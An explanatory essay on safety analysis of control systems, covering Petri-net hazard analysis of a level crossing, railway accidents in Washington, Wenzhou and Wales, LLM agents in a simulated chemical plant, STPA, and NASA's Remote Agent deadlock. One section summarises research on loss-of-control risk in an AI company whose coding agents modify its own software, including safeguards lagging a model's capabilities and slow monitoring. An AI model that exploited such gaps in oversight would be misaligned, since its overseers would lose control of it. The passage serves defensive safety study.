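The interlocking proofs assume that track circuits, points and drivers behave correctly. Nancy Leveson and Janice Stolzy, of the University of California, Irvine, developed an early way to include equipment and human failures in a model, using Petri nets. They published it in *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets* (1985) and a journal article, *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets* (1987). The 1985 paper uses the example of a road that crosses a railway. A controller lowers a gate before a train arrives and raises it after the train has passed. The hazard is a train in the crossing while the gate is up.

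### Building the net

The net has twelve places. Four represent the train's position and two the gate's. The other six belong to the controller: two incoming signals, two outgoing commands, and a record of whether the gate should be up or down. Seven transitions move the tokens:

| Transition | Takes a token from each of | Puts a token into each of |
|---|---|---|
| `approach` | train approaching | train before crossing, approach signal |
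| `enter` | train before crossing | train in crossing |
| `leave` | train in crossing | train past, departure signal |
| `order down` | approach signal, record "up" | record "down", lower command |
| `order up` | departure signal, record "down" | record "up", raise command |
| `lower` | lower command, gate up | gate down |
| `raise` | raise command, gate down | gate up |

At the start, the train is approaching, the gate is up and the record is "up". After `approach` fires, either `order down` or `enter` can fire. Nothing in the net makes the train wait, so it can enter before the controller orders the gate down, or after the order but before the gate falls. A forward search finds 13 reachable markings, of which only these two are hazardous.

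### Backwards from the hazard

To limit state explosion, Leveson and Stolzy also search backwards. They start from a partial marking, here "train in crossing, gate up", leave every other place unspecified, and run the transitions in reverse. Only two transitions could have completed the hazard:

- `raise` could have lifted the gate with the train inside. This needs a raise command while the train is in the crossing, but the controller gives that command only after the train has left. Without faults this cannot happen, so the search drops it.
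- `enter` could have moved the train in while the gate was up. In the marking before that, the train stood before the crossing with the gate up, which is not yet dangerous. Another step was also possible there, either `order down` or `lower`.

Leveson and Stolzy call a marking critical if it is itself low-risk and has one path to the hazard and another that avoids it. The search stops at critical markings, where the designer blocks the path to the hazard. If a marking has no path that avoids the hazard, the search goes back another step. If it gets back to the initial marking, the design needs more thorough changes.

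The method never checks whether a critical marking is reachable. Leveson and Stolzy argue that blocking a path that could never occur does no harm, although they concede that it can reduce performance. The method also doesn't always save work. If the hazard is unreachable, the full backward graph can be larger than the forward one, or even infinite.

An interlock, an extra place that forces one event to come before another, can block the path. Here the new place is called "permission". `lower` now also puts a token into it, and `enter` cannot fire without that token. Physically, this could be a signal that shows the train driver when to proceed. The net can then go through only one sequence, in which the gate falls before the train enters and rises after it leaves.

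A count of tokens proves that the interlock works:

gate up + permission + train in crossing + departure signal + raise command = 1

The sum starts at 1 because the gate is up. Each transition either doesn't change the tokens in these five places or moves one token between them, so the sum stays at 1. The train therefore cannot be in the crossing while the gate is up, and the same holds for any number of trains.

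The other way is a time limit. Leveson and Stolzy use time Petri nets, which give every transition a minimum and a maximum time. A transition can fire only after it has been continuously possible for the minimum time, and it must fire by the maximum unless something disables it first. The gate falls before the train enters if

Min(`enter`) > Max(`order down`) + Max(`lower`)

The condition adds the two maximum times because the gate starts to fall only after the controller has reacted. Bourdil, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016) model a similar crossing in *Symmetry Reduction for Time Petri Net State Classes*. A train takes 3 to 5 time units to reach the road, the controller reacts at once, and the gate takes 1 to 2 units to close. The condition holds because 3 > 0 + 2.

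### Failures as extra transitions

Leveson and Stolzy distinguish a failure, which is an event, from a fault, which is the condition it leaves behind. They model a failure as an extra transition in the net. This transition removes a signal's token to represent its loss, or adds a token to represent a spurious command. An event is late if it exceeds the maximum time of its transition, and a modeller can represent this lateness with a slower alternative transition.

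A failure transition can also put a token into a place that represents the resulting fault. Earlier work on communication protocols mostly treated failures as lost or spurious tokens, which works well for lost messages. For other equipment, the analyst may need to know, for example, whether a failed bit is stuck at one or at zero.

Without a limit, a failure transition can fire forever. A counter place sets a limit because each failure uses up one of its tokens. If the counter starts with two tokens, the fault model allows at most two such failures.

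With the interlock in place, Leveson and Stolzy still find three single failures that lead to the hazard:

- The driver ignores the signal and enters the crossing.
- The gate rises without a command.
- The controller sends a spurious raise command.

Each of them adds a token to the sum above, so that it becomes 2 and the proof no longer applies.

### When the approach signal is lost

Now add a failure transition, `lose`, that removes the approach signal before the controller reads it. Without the interlock, the following run leads to the hazard:

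1. `approach` fires, so the train is before the crossing and the signal is waiting.
2. `lose` fires and removes the signal. The gate and the controller's record both stay "up".
3. `order down` cannot fire without the signal, but `enter` can.
4. `enter` fires, and the train is in the crossing with the gate up.

The time limit doesn't help, because a gate that receives no command never starts to fall, however slow the train is.

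With the interlock, the run stops after step 2 because `enter` needs a permission token, only `lower` produces one, and `lower` needs a command that the controller never sends. The train waits before the crossing, which is a protective state, whereas in the original design a missing message let it through. The approach signal is not part of the sum, so the interlock works for any number of lost signals.

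This protection depends on several assumptions:

- The driver sees the signal, obeys it and has enough room to stop.
- The signal never shows "proceed" through a fault of its own.
- Permission depends on the gate's actual position. In the net, `lower` closes the gate and gives permission in one step, but a real crossing needs a sensor that confirms the gate is down.
- Each permission is used by one train or withdrawn. If a driver passes the signal without permission and the gate then falls, an unused token remains. The next train could enter on that token after the gate has risen again.

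### Recoverable, fault-tolerant and fail-safe

The waiting train is safe, but it may wait forever. Leveson and Stolzy's definitions separate these two aspects. They call a marking faulty if every path to it contains a failure, and legal if some path to it contains none. (The comparison has to ignore the counter, which never refills.)

- **Recoverable:** after the failure, the system returns to a legal marking within an acceptable time. There must be finitely many faulty markings, with no dead ends and no loops among them. On every path back, the maximum times must add up to less than the limit.
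- **Fault-tolerant:** the system is recoverable, and every complete run contains all the steps of a correct run in the right order, possibly with others in between.
- **Fail-safe:** no path after the failure leads to a high-risk marking, even if the system never returns to normal.

Fail-safety is a safety property, while recoverability is a claim that the system will return to normal operation in time. A design can have different limits for these properties. For example, it might tolerate one failure, recover from two and remain fail-safe after three.

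When the approach signal is lost, the crossing with the interlock is fail-safe, but it is not recoverable because the net has no way out of the state where the train is waiting. Resending the signal would make it recoverable if the counter limits the losses and the repeats come soon enough. Otherwise someone has to notice the train and intervene, which the net does not model.

A system can also be recoverable without being fail-safe, as Leveson and Stolzy's remedy for the spurious raise command shows. They add one transition that ignores the command if the gate is already up, and another that lowers the gate if it is up but recorded as down. The gate is also in that state during normal operation, between `order down` and `lower`, so the second transition must wait longer than the gate ever takes to fall.

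The 30 markings listed for the repaired net still include the hazard. If the spurious command comes while a train is in the crossing and the gate responds before the train leaves, the road is open until the correction takes effect. A lock that holds the gate down while a train occupies the crossing would prevent this, but it needs its own reliable train detector and wouldn't stop a broken gate from rising.

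### What timing costs

Adding time limits to the net can only remove reachable markings. Leveson and Stolzy therefore search the untimed net first and then work out which time limits would rule out the hazard. Checking the timed net directly is harder because clocks can take infinitely many values. Tools group the resulting states into state classes, each consisting of a marking and a set of inequalities that limit when the next transitions may fire.

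Berthomieu and Dal Zilio (2013), in *State Classes vs Essential States*, count 11 state classes for a crossing with one train and 123 with two. Bourdil and colleagues give figures for more tracks, with one train on each, and show how much two simplifications save:

| Tracks | All state classes | Treating identical trains as interchangeable | Keeping only the markings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
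| 3 | 3,101 | 578 | 172 | 41 |
| 4 | 134,501 | 6,453 | 1,175 | 76 |
| 5 | 8,557,621 | 84,510 | 10,972 | 143 |
| 6 | 697,913,229 | 1,183,782 | 128,115 | 274 |

For six tracks, the full calculation took nearly seven hours, and the version with both simplifications took 0.02 seconds. Markings are enough to check that no train is in the crossing while the gate is open, but they don't show how long the gate takes to close.

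In *State Space Computation and Analysis of Time Petri Nets*, Gardey, Roux and Roux check the first property for four trains and find no violation. To check a deadline such as "the barrier closes within δ of a train's approach", they translate the net into a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. The computation needed to check the automaton grows exponentially with the number of clocks, so they remove redundant ones, reducing the four-train model from 29 clocks to 6. Neither this model nor that of Bourdil and colleagues includes lost signals, so both results concern a crossing that works as designed.

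Timing also affects whether reachability is decidable. An algorithm can always determine whether a marking is reachable in an ordinary Petri net, although it may take impractically long. No algorithm can do this for all time Petri nets, but it is possible for bounded ones, in which the number of tokens in each place has an upper limit. A failure transition that can create raise commands without limit makes the net unbounded. The counter prevents this, so it also keeps the timed problem decidable.

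### Adding faults automatically

Leveson and Stolzy add each failure transition by hand, which is slow and error-prone for a large system. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool, xSAP, that automates this step. It takes a model of the system without faults, a library of fault types, and instructions on which component can have which fault. The library includes outputs that get stuck, take random values or gradually decline, and the user can make a fault permanent or sporadic. xSAP then generates an extended model that contains both normal and faulty behavior.

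A model checker then looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that can cause a given hazard. xSAP arranges them in a fault tree, a diagram that connects the hazard to its causes through AND and OR gates. For the level crossing with its interlock, the tree would have one OR gate above the three single failures that Leveson and Stolzy found, and the lost approach signal would not appear. If the crossing gate had a lock, the spurious raise command would cause the hazard only if the lock also failed, so these two faults would come under an AND gate.

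xSAP can also calculate the probability of the hazard, assuming that faults are independent unless the user specifies a common cause. Suppose the spurious command and the lock failure each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. If they are independent, the probability of both is 1 in 100 million. A power surge that causes both with a probability of 1 in a million would make the combination about 100 times as likely. Bittner and colleagues give the example of debris from a burst engine that damages several parts of an aircraft at once.

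In 2015, Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), the Italian research institute that develops xSAP, used the tool to add faults to a formal model of an aircraft's wheel brake system and compute fault trees from it. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) uses COMPASTA, a design tool that builds on xSAP, to add sensor faults to a model of an airliner's autopilot.

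With single sensors, even a slow decline in one reading made the autopilot miss its requirements for settling at the commanded vertical speed. Bozzano and colleagues then tripled each sensor and added a voter that averages the two readings that agree, or all three if all agree or none do. All four requirements held with one faulty sensor in each group of three. But if two sensors decline at the same rate, they agree with each other and outvote the healthy one. The published voting rule also omits the case where the middle reading agrees with both others but those two disagree, which a drifting sensor can produce.

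These results are weaker than a proof. The team used the model checker to choose which fault combinations to cover, but checked the requirements on simulated flights. It also tested the tripled sensors at only one noise level and one rate of decline.

The results also depend on how accurately the fault types describe real failures. *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2025) tested this on an e-bike with another tool, Simulink Fault Analyzer. The researchers modelled all 13 faults in their benchmark, but an expert judged only seven of the models accurate. An analysis based on the other six would have traced the effects of faults that behave differently on a real e-bike.

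## Failures outside the fault model: three railways and a simulated chemical plant

A proof about control logic links the commands a system gives to the information it holds. For a railway, the full argument has three parts:

- `G (proceed → reads free)`: a train gets permission only if the equipment reports the track ahead as free. A proof can establish this from the logic.
- `G (reads free → is free)`: the report is correct. This is an assumption about the equipment.
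- `G (proceed → is free)`: no train gets permission to enter an occupied track. Passengers need this one, and it follows only from the other two together.

Official investigations of three railway failures show how the second part can fail. The control logic received a wrong report in Washington in 2009 and an out-of-date one near Wenzhou, China, in 2011. On the Welsh coast in 2017, safety data disappeared without warning. The proofs discussed for each case are hypothetical and illustrate what a correct proof of the logic could have established on the day.

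### Washington, 2009: a track circuit that missed a train

On 22 June 2009 a Metrorail train in Washington, D.C., ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency crews took 52 people to hospital. In *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, traced the collision to one track circuit 738 feet (225 metres) long.

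Metrorail's track circuits use a coded audio-frequency signal. A transmitter feeds it into the rails at one end of the circuit, and a receiver at the other end keeps a relay raised while the signal is strong enough. A raised relay means the track is free. A train's wheels short-circuit the rails, so the signal no longer reaches the receiver and the relay drops. A dead transmitter or a broken cable has the same effect, so any fault that removes the signal stops the following train.

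The fault at Fort Totten supplied a false signal instead. The transmitter's amplifier produced bursts of unwanted oscillation, which travelled through the metal equipment rack to the receiver. They occurred only while the transmitter was sending, so they had the same rhythm as the real signal and the receiver accepted them. Five days before the collision, a crew had replaced a trackside component and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to get the circuit working. At that setting the bursts could hold up the relay with a train on the track. (In later tests the fault disappeared at 30 per cent, but also at 60.)

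For five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train, but there was no accident. An undetected train receives no speed command, which its controls treat as an order to stop, but fast trains had enough momentum to roll on to the next circuit, which detected them. On 22 June traffic was heavy, and train 214 entered the faulty circuit at about 25 mph instead of the permitted 45. The fail-safe response stopped it entirely within that circuit, where the system could not detect it.

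Train 112 had stopped behind another train. After 39 seconds at zero, its speed command returned to 55 mph and it accelerated automatically. The collision cut the power 48 seconds later. The driver had pressed the emergency brake, and the brakes worked, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train until it was too late to avoid hitting it.

A proof that the logic never sends a train towards an occupied circuit would have been valid throughout, because "occupied", as in Eriksson's model, means only that the track circuit reports a train. The logic also used only current readings. Comparing them with earlier readings could have exposed the fault, since a train cannot leave one circuit without appearing on the next.

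The control centre's software did make such comparisons, but it raised about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and classed them as minor. If no controller acknowledged an alarm within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it, so an alarm could disappear before anyone had looked at it. If a train's image disappeared from the display for 30 seconds, the software deleted the train as a presumed false detection and raised no alarm. The NTSB did not blame the controllers, who in its view had become thoroughly desensitised.

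The operator had already encountered the fault, but the formal analysis did not include it. A 1980 fault tree of events that could lead to a collision left out the components of the train control system. The manufacturer knew that its amplifiers could oscillate continuously but considered this harmless. In 2005, two near-collisions occurred close to Rosslyn station after a track circuit failed to detect stopped trains. Archived data show that this circuit had been failing to detect trains since at least 1988. After the near-collisions, the operator wrote a better test procedure, but none of the technicians whom the investigators interviewed knew about it. After the Fort Totten collision, engineers tested 1,482 track circuits and found 82 with oscillation in both transmitter and receiver. In eight of these, the oscillation was strong enough to need correction.

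### Wenzhou, 2011: a signal that stayed green

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train stalled near Wenzhou, in eastern China, after a lightning strike. A second train hit it from behind, and four carriages fell from a bridge. Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012) gives the toll as 40 dead and 172 injured.

Five days after the crash, the new head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau told investigators that the lightning had left the signal system unable to change a green light to red, Railway Gazette reported at the time. The government published its full findings on 28 December. In Railway Gazette's summary, a fuse failed in an LKD2-T1 signal control unit, one signal then wrongly showed green, and the failure appears to have disabled train detection as well. According to MCLC's *Wenzhou rail disaster essay*, which circulated on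 a mailing list about Chinese culture, the fuse failure cut off communication and froze the signal at green.

Railway signals normally turn red when they lose power, but these accounts point to a partial failure that this rule doesn't cover. The equipment stopped receiving new information but could still control the signal, and it kept acting on its last record, which showed the track as free.

A proof that the signal shows green only when the recorded state of the track is "free" would have remained valid. The record was accurate when the equipment made it, so a check for impossible values would have found nothing wrong, and only a check of the record's age could have shown that it was out of date.

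People had a chance to intervene. A station technician near Wenzhou noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth that was falsely showing green. The mistake is understandable, because a signal stuck at green looks like one that works. Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011) also mentions missteps by train controllers, and Han (2012) quotes the official report as blaming inadequate safety procedures and a poor emergency response along with "serious design flaws". So a better fuse or signal unit would have fixed only part of the problem.

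### Cambrian Coast, 2017: speed limits that vanished

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no lineside signals. A computer called the Radio Block Centre radios each train its permission to proceed and the speed limits that apply. Signallers enter temporary limits through a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the Radio Block Centre. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary limits, all set to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming.

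*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a failure that began with a protective state. At about 23:10 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that the Block Centre had already given to another train. The Block Centre restarted itself, as designed for such conflicts, and issued no permissions during the restart. Such restarts happened ten to twelve times a year.

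The danger came from returning to service. The Block Centre kept the temporary limits in volatile memory, so the restart erased them. GEST should have sent them again, but the part of its program responsible, the Operation thread, had failed. A corrupted database probably caused the failure, but RAIB cannot be certain because staff deleted the database and lost the logs while restoring the service.

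The designers had allowed for a faulty upload. GEST met only SIL 2, whereas the Block Centre had to meet SIL 4, the highest safety level, so a signaller had to compare the limits on the GEST screen with a printed list before letting trains run. But the Operation thread also supplied the screen. After the thread failed, the screen kept showing the limits from before the restart, each with a green flag, and they matched the printed list. The software should have disabled the button for resuming service if anything was inconsistent, but it enabled the button.

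There were two small clues. The flags normally disappear and return one by one, but this time they all came back at once. An error message also appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. Neither the user manual nor the signallers' training explained such messages.

The next morning, four trains ran without the temporary speed limits. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near a level crossing at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault in the information on the cab display. By then the limits had been missing from the system for almost eleven hours. Nobody was hurt.

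A proof could have shown that every permission respects every limit in the Block Centre's memory. Safety on the line also requires the memory to contain every limit that should be in force. That morning it contained no temporary limits, so the proved statement would have been true for them only because there were none to check.

### What the logic would have needed to know

Once someone has named one of these faults, adding it to a model is easy. In a net like Leveson and Stolzy's, it takes one more failure transition, and a model checker would return a run that reaches the hazard. Preventing that run is harder, because a controller that receives the same inputs in two situations gives the same commands in both. If a track circuit reads "free" both with and without a train, logic that relies on that reading alone must either stop trains on free track or admit them to occupied track. To avoid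 both, the controller needs more information.

Each of the three gaps calls for different information, and each remedy depends on a new assumption:

| Gap | Extra condition before a train may proceed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong reading, as in Washington | Any train that has left one circuit has appeared on the next, or a second detector agrees | The other circuit or detector doesn't fail in the same way |
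| An out-of-date reading, as at Wenzhou | The reading is less than d seconds old | The time stamp records when the sensor took the reading |
| Lost data, as on the Cambrian Coast | The limits in memory match an independent list | The comparison reads the memory itself |

The assumption about time stamps is easy to violate. If an intermediate computer repeats its last value once a second and gives each copy a new time stamp, the reading always appears fresh. The Cambrian requirements had a similar weakness. They specified a screen that refreshed regularly with data from the Block Centre, but didn't require a separate path for that data. According to RAIB, either a separate path or a monitor that checks whether the Operation thread is working would have prevented the failure.

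### Eleven interlocks and a valve that won't open

In the three railway cases, nothing triggered a protective command in time. A system can also give the correct command to equipment that cannot carry it out. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) includes this possibility in a simulated chemical plant that language-model agents help run.

A model with 113 variables simulates a hypothetical plant in which a reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen and a distillation column separates the liquids. Eight automatic controllers keep temperatures, pressures and levels steady. The agents can change the controllers' target values or start a standby pump, for example, but they cannot bypass the plant's eleven interlocks, which are automatic functions that override normal control when a measurement crosses a limit. Six of the interlocks also stop the plant.

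The automatic controllers request a command, the agents may modify it, the interlocks may override it, and the equipment then carries out the resulting command as far as its condition allows. If the hydrogen vent has degraded, for example, it may open to only 20 per cent. When the reactor reaches 4.00 bar, an interlock turns off the heating and orders the vent and a separate blowdown valve to open fully. A proof that the interlock gives this order at 4.00 bar is correct even though the degraded vent cannot open fully. The blowdown valve and the loss of heating protect the reactor.

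In the model, the condenser's capacity to cool vapour from the column is proportional to the opening of its water valve multiplied by an effectiveness factor. The valve is normally about 60 per cent open, and one of the faults cuts the effectiveness to 0.2. If the normal value is 1, then at the same temperatures a fully open valve provides 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 units of cooling instead of the usual 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. So when the interlock orders the valve fully open, the condenser provides only a third of its normal cooling. The same interlock also cuts off the steam that produces the vapour, which matters more in this case.

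Vyas and Mercangöz tested four fairly small language models on 20 scenarios with one or more faults. They compared five ways of checking an agent's proposed action before the plant carries it out:

- only a check that the plant can execute the command
- a language model that acts as judge
- a simulation of the consequences
- fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating limits
- the same rules combined with a projection of the consequences

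Without agents, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an assumed cost of $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and some form of validation, the plant stopped in 5 to 8 scenarios, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. With the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios without validation, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with the language-model judge. In four scenarios with a failed condenser, no single action that the researchers evaluated could have kept the plant running.

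These results are better evidence that the agents can keep a plant in production than that they can keep it safe. A stop is the protective state here, so fewer stops mean that the agents needed protection less often. The simulation ends as soon as an interlock orders a stop, so it doesn't show whether the pressure then falls. The interlocks also read the true state of the simulated plant, even when the ordinary sensors are wrong, which rules out a fault like the one in Washington. Simulated time pauses while the agents compute, and the simulation that checks their actions is an exact copy of the simulated plant. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the interlock limits for the benchmark without a formal hazard study.

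To show that a command has its intended effect, a proof needs a further claim, such as `G (vent ordered open → F≤T pressure below limit)`. That claim is about valves, pipes and chemistry as well as logic, and it needs a realistic T. In Washington the emergency brake worked as designed, but by the time the driver could use it, too little track was left to stop the train.

### Searching for unsafe commands with STPA

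A fault model can only include faults that someone has thought of, so analysts use structured methods to look for more. Nancy Leveson, whose Petri nets appeared in the previous section, later developed one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start from an accident that must not happen and look for commands that could lead to it, even when every part is working. A controller can act unsafely by giving a command, failing to give it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too early or too late.

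Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel, in *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety using STPA and Promise Theory*, apply the method to a simplified European train control system. Its trackside controller gives trains permission to move, based partly on the positions that they report by radio. One unsafe command leads through these steps:

1. **Loss:** people on a train die or are injured.
2. **Hazard:** a train doesn't keep a safe distance from other trains or obstacles.
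3. **Unsafe control action:** the controller gives a train permission to move when the risk that its path crosses another train or an obstacle is intolerable.
4. **Constraint:** in the normal operating mode, the controller must not give permission for a path that may cross trains or obstacles known at the time of the request.
5. **Information needed:** the permissions already granted, the reported position of each train, the time of each report, and the readings of detectors on the track.
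6. **Assumptions:** every train reports its position at regular intervals and with known accuracy. This in turn requires a working radio connection, a valid position and the correct setting for the interval.

Schaber and colleagues treat each assumption as a promise by one part of the system to another. Experts rate their confidence that each promise will hold on a scale from 0 to 1. A promise cannot score higher than any condition it depends on, so a weak radio link limits the score of everything that relies on it.

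The fifth step calls for the age of a report, which was missing at Wenzhou, and a second source of train positions, which could have helped in Washington. But the constraint in the fourth step covers only *known* trains and obstacles. A controller that had lost its data in a restart could satisfy it, much as the Cambrian Block Centre applied every limit it still had. The method would catch this only if the analyst also asked how the controller could lose its data.

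### The same method inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They chose these methods because fault trees trace accidents to failed parts, while some hazards arise from the way working parts interact. One of the eight hazards they identify is that the safeguards don't match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use, which can happen even when every safeguard works as specified.

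The corresponding constraint requires that the safeguards always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities. A company can enforce this only if it has a correct and current measure of those capabilities. A capability test therefore has the same role as a track circuit and can be wrong or out of date in the same ways.

A companion method, which looks for gaps in a planned chain of responsibility, produced more specific findings. One was that a monitoring delay of 30 minutes may be too long, given how fast agents act. Carlucci and colleagues also found that nobody is named in the public documents they studied as having the authority to pause or restrict a model, though they note that such a person may well exist inside the company. Still, a proof that an agent escalates to a human is of little use if nobody is responsible for responding.

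### What a list of faults cannot guarantee

Analysts can also work from a fixed set of categories. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven layers for AI agents and robots: physical state, sensors, data, computing, actuators, environment and time. Each layer can fail through corruption, delay, omission, replay of old information or abuse of the connections between parts. Analysts can link the resulting 35 combinations into failure paths. In the paper's example, corrupted sensor readings corrupt a warehouse robot's data, its computation then runs late, it misses its deadline for stopping, and it moves unsafely.

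The three railway failures fit this scheme fairly well. Washington had a corrupted sensor reading, Wenzhou had something close to a replay, and the Cambrian Coast had an omission of data. But each category covers many possible faults, and an analyst could have written "the track circuit gives a wrong reading" without suspecting that an amplifier would send a false signal through an equipment rack. Karim and colleagues also calculate a risk score for each path. The scores use default values and are suitable only for comparison, and a path that nobody has thought of gets no score.

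Listing the right hazard is also not enough. The designers of the Cambrian system had considered that GEST might fail to send or display the correct limits, and they wrote a requirement that the screen must always agree with the data from the Block Centre. However, the test for this requirement didn't check what would happen if the software failed, and no document stated that the upload and the screen had to be independent. RAIB could not establish why the analysis missed their shared dependence on one thread.

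STPA does not guarantee a complete list of hazards either. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same sources, and they describe their own results as exploratory rather than exhaustive. The method does make an analyst's judgements easier to examine.

Some measures work even against faults that nobody has listed. The NTSB recommends redundancy, such as a second, independent way of detecting trains. Removing the need for a vulnerable step can also work. A French high-speed line was due to use the same arrangement as the Cambrian Coast, but its designers moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart. They wanted to spare track maintenance staff from checking the limits after each restart, and didn't know that the change also removed a danger. Redundancy is harder to get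 right because the backup has to be truly independent, and the Cambrian designers mistakenly believed that their signallers' check was.

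## Remote Agent: a deadlock in flight after model checking

Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program, controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe during an experiment in May 1999. It failed because of an error in its own code, whereas in the railway failures sound control logic acted on wrong or missing data. Two years earlier, a team at NASA's Ames Research Center had model checked part of the program and found an error of the same kind, but their model did not include the code that failed in flight.

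### What the executive did

A spacecraft normally follows a detailed, timed list of commands from the ground. Remote Agent received goals instead, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and worked out the commands itself. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three main parts:

- The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks.
- The executive carried out the tasks, several at a time, by sending commands to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software.
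- Livingstone, a diagnosis program, worked out from sensor readings which devices had failed and suggested repairs.

If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a protective standby state and asked the planner for a new plan. The spacecraft could only reach standby this way if the executive was still running.

Tasks that run at the same time can conflict, for example when one needs the camera on and another tries to turn it off. Each task therefore had to lock the conditions it needed, such as "camera on", in a lock table. A database recorded which conditions held. A background process called the daemon compared the table with the database, and if a locked condition no longer held, it had to interrupt the tasks that relied on it.

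### Modelling the lock table by hand

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the Ames team modelled this mechanism in April and May 1997 using SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run side by side. SPIN cannot read Lisp, the executive's programming language, so the team rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp by hand as 500 lines in SPIN's language. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and limited the model to a few tasks and conditions.

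The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, in 20 seconds or less. Nobody proved that the simplified model preserved every error in the program, so finding no errors in the model would not have shown that the program's 3,000 lines were correct. However, every error the team found in the model was also in the Lisp code.

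They checked two properties:

- **Release:** a task releases all its locks before it ends. This is a safety property.
- **Abort:** if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it is eventually terminated. This is a liveness property, which the team wrote in the form `G (condition broken → F tasks informed)`.

Neither property mentions the standby state or the people on the ground.

The team found five errors. One violated the release property, three violated the abort property, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The first four appear only when processes take turns in an unexpected order. In the release error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before the task released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors without model checking.

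### How the daemon could miss a failure

One of the abort errors was in the daemon. The daemon slept until a change to the lock table or the database triggered a signal. A signal wakes only a process that is already asleep, so each signal also added 1 to an event counter. Before sleeping, the daemon compared the counters with the total it had last recorded, and did another round of checks if they had changed.

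SPIN found a run that defeats this precaution. Suppose a task has locked "camera on":

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database, and they agree.
2. It compares the event counters with its recorded total. They also agree, so its next step is to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, the scheduler switches to another process. The camera loses power, the database changes, the counter goes up and a signal goes out. The daemon is not yet asleep, so the signal has no effect.
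4. The scheduler switches back to the daemon, which goes to sleep.

The counter now records the event, but the daemon reads it only when awake. Unless a later change wakes the daemon, the task continues to rely on a camera that is off. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which processes run. The team suggested putting the test and the sleep into a critical section, which is code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

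### An engine that stayed on

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. In a planned test, the camera appeared to be stuck on, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for this. It then photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the engine to stop as expected.

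According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), Remote Agent could ask the ground for help with problems it couldn't fix. But NASA's accounts of the deadlock mention no such request. The ground team noticed the failure because they had prepared a list of predicted events before the flight. Remote Agent's parts sent regular "still alive" messages, but a program can keep sending these while one part of it is stuck.

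The spacecraft was healthy, so the team avoided anything that might destroy evidence and sent commands to find out more about the executive's state. A radio signal took about 13.5 minutes to make the round trip. By late afternoon they had found the cause and stopped the experiment. Two of the executive's threads, which run side by side, had deadlocked because each was waiting for a signal that only the other could send. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, which managed the mission, reports that the error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

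The team quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Late changes were already hard to get approved. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that a review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes before the flight, including 6 of the last 10. The faulty code therefore ran again on Friday, in a new six-hour test with a backup procedure in case the deadlock returned. It did not return, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

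Friday's test revealed a different weakness. A message about the state of the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The designers knew that lost messages could cause this, but had considered repeating the readings regularly to be beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless.

According to NASA's reports from the time, the team stopped the experiment and never sent the patch. Some popular accounts differ. *Very Remote Debugging* says the team fixed the running code in space. In CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, Ron Garret, who designed the executive's programming language, recalls that they freed the stuck process by sending it an event and then let the test continue. NASA's reports are probably more reliable, since Garret was speaking decades later and apparently misremembers the signal delay as an hour.

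### Ground control as the fallback

Remote Agent could communicate with the rest of the spacecraft only through the RAX manager, a program in the ordinary flight software. This is complete mediation. On a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, the manager would cut off Remote Agent's communication and then stop it, without the executive's cooperation. Nayak and colleagues say this arrangement helped convince the mission's managers that they could easily take back control of the spacecraft.

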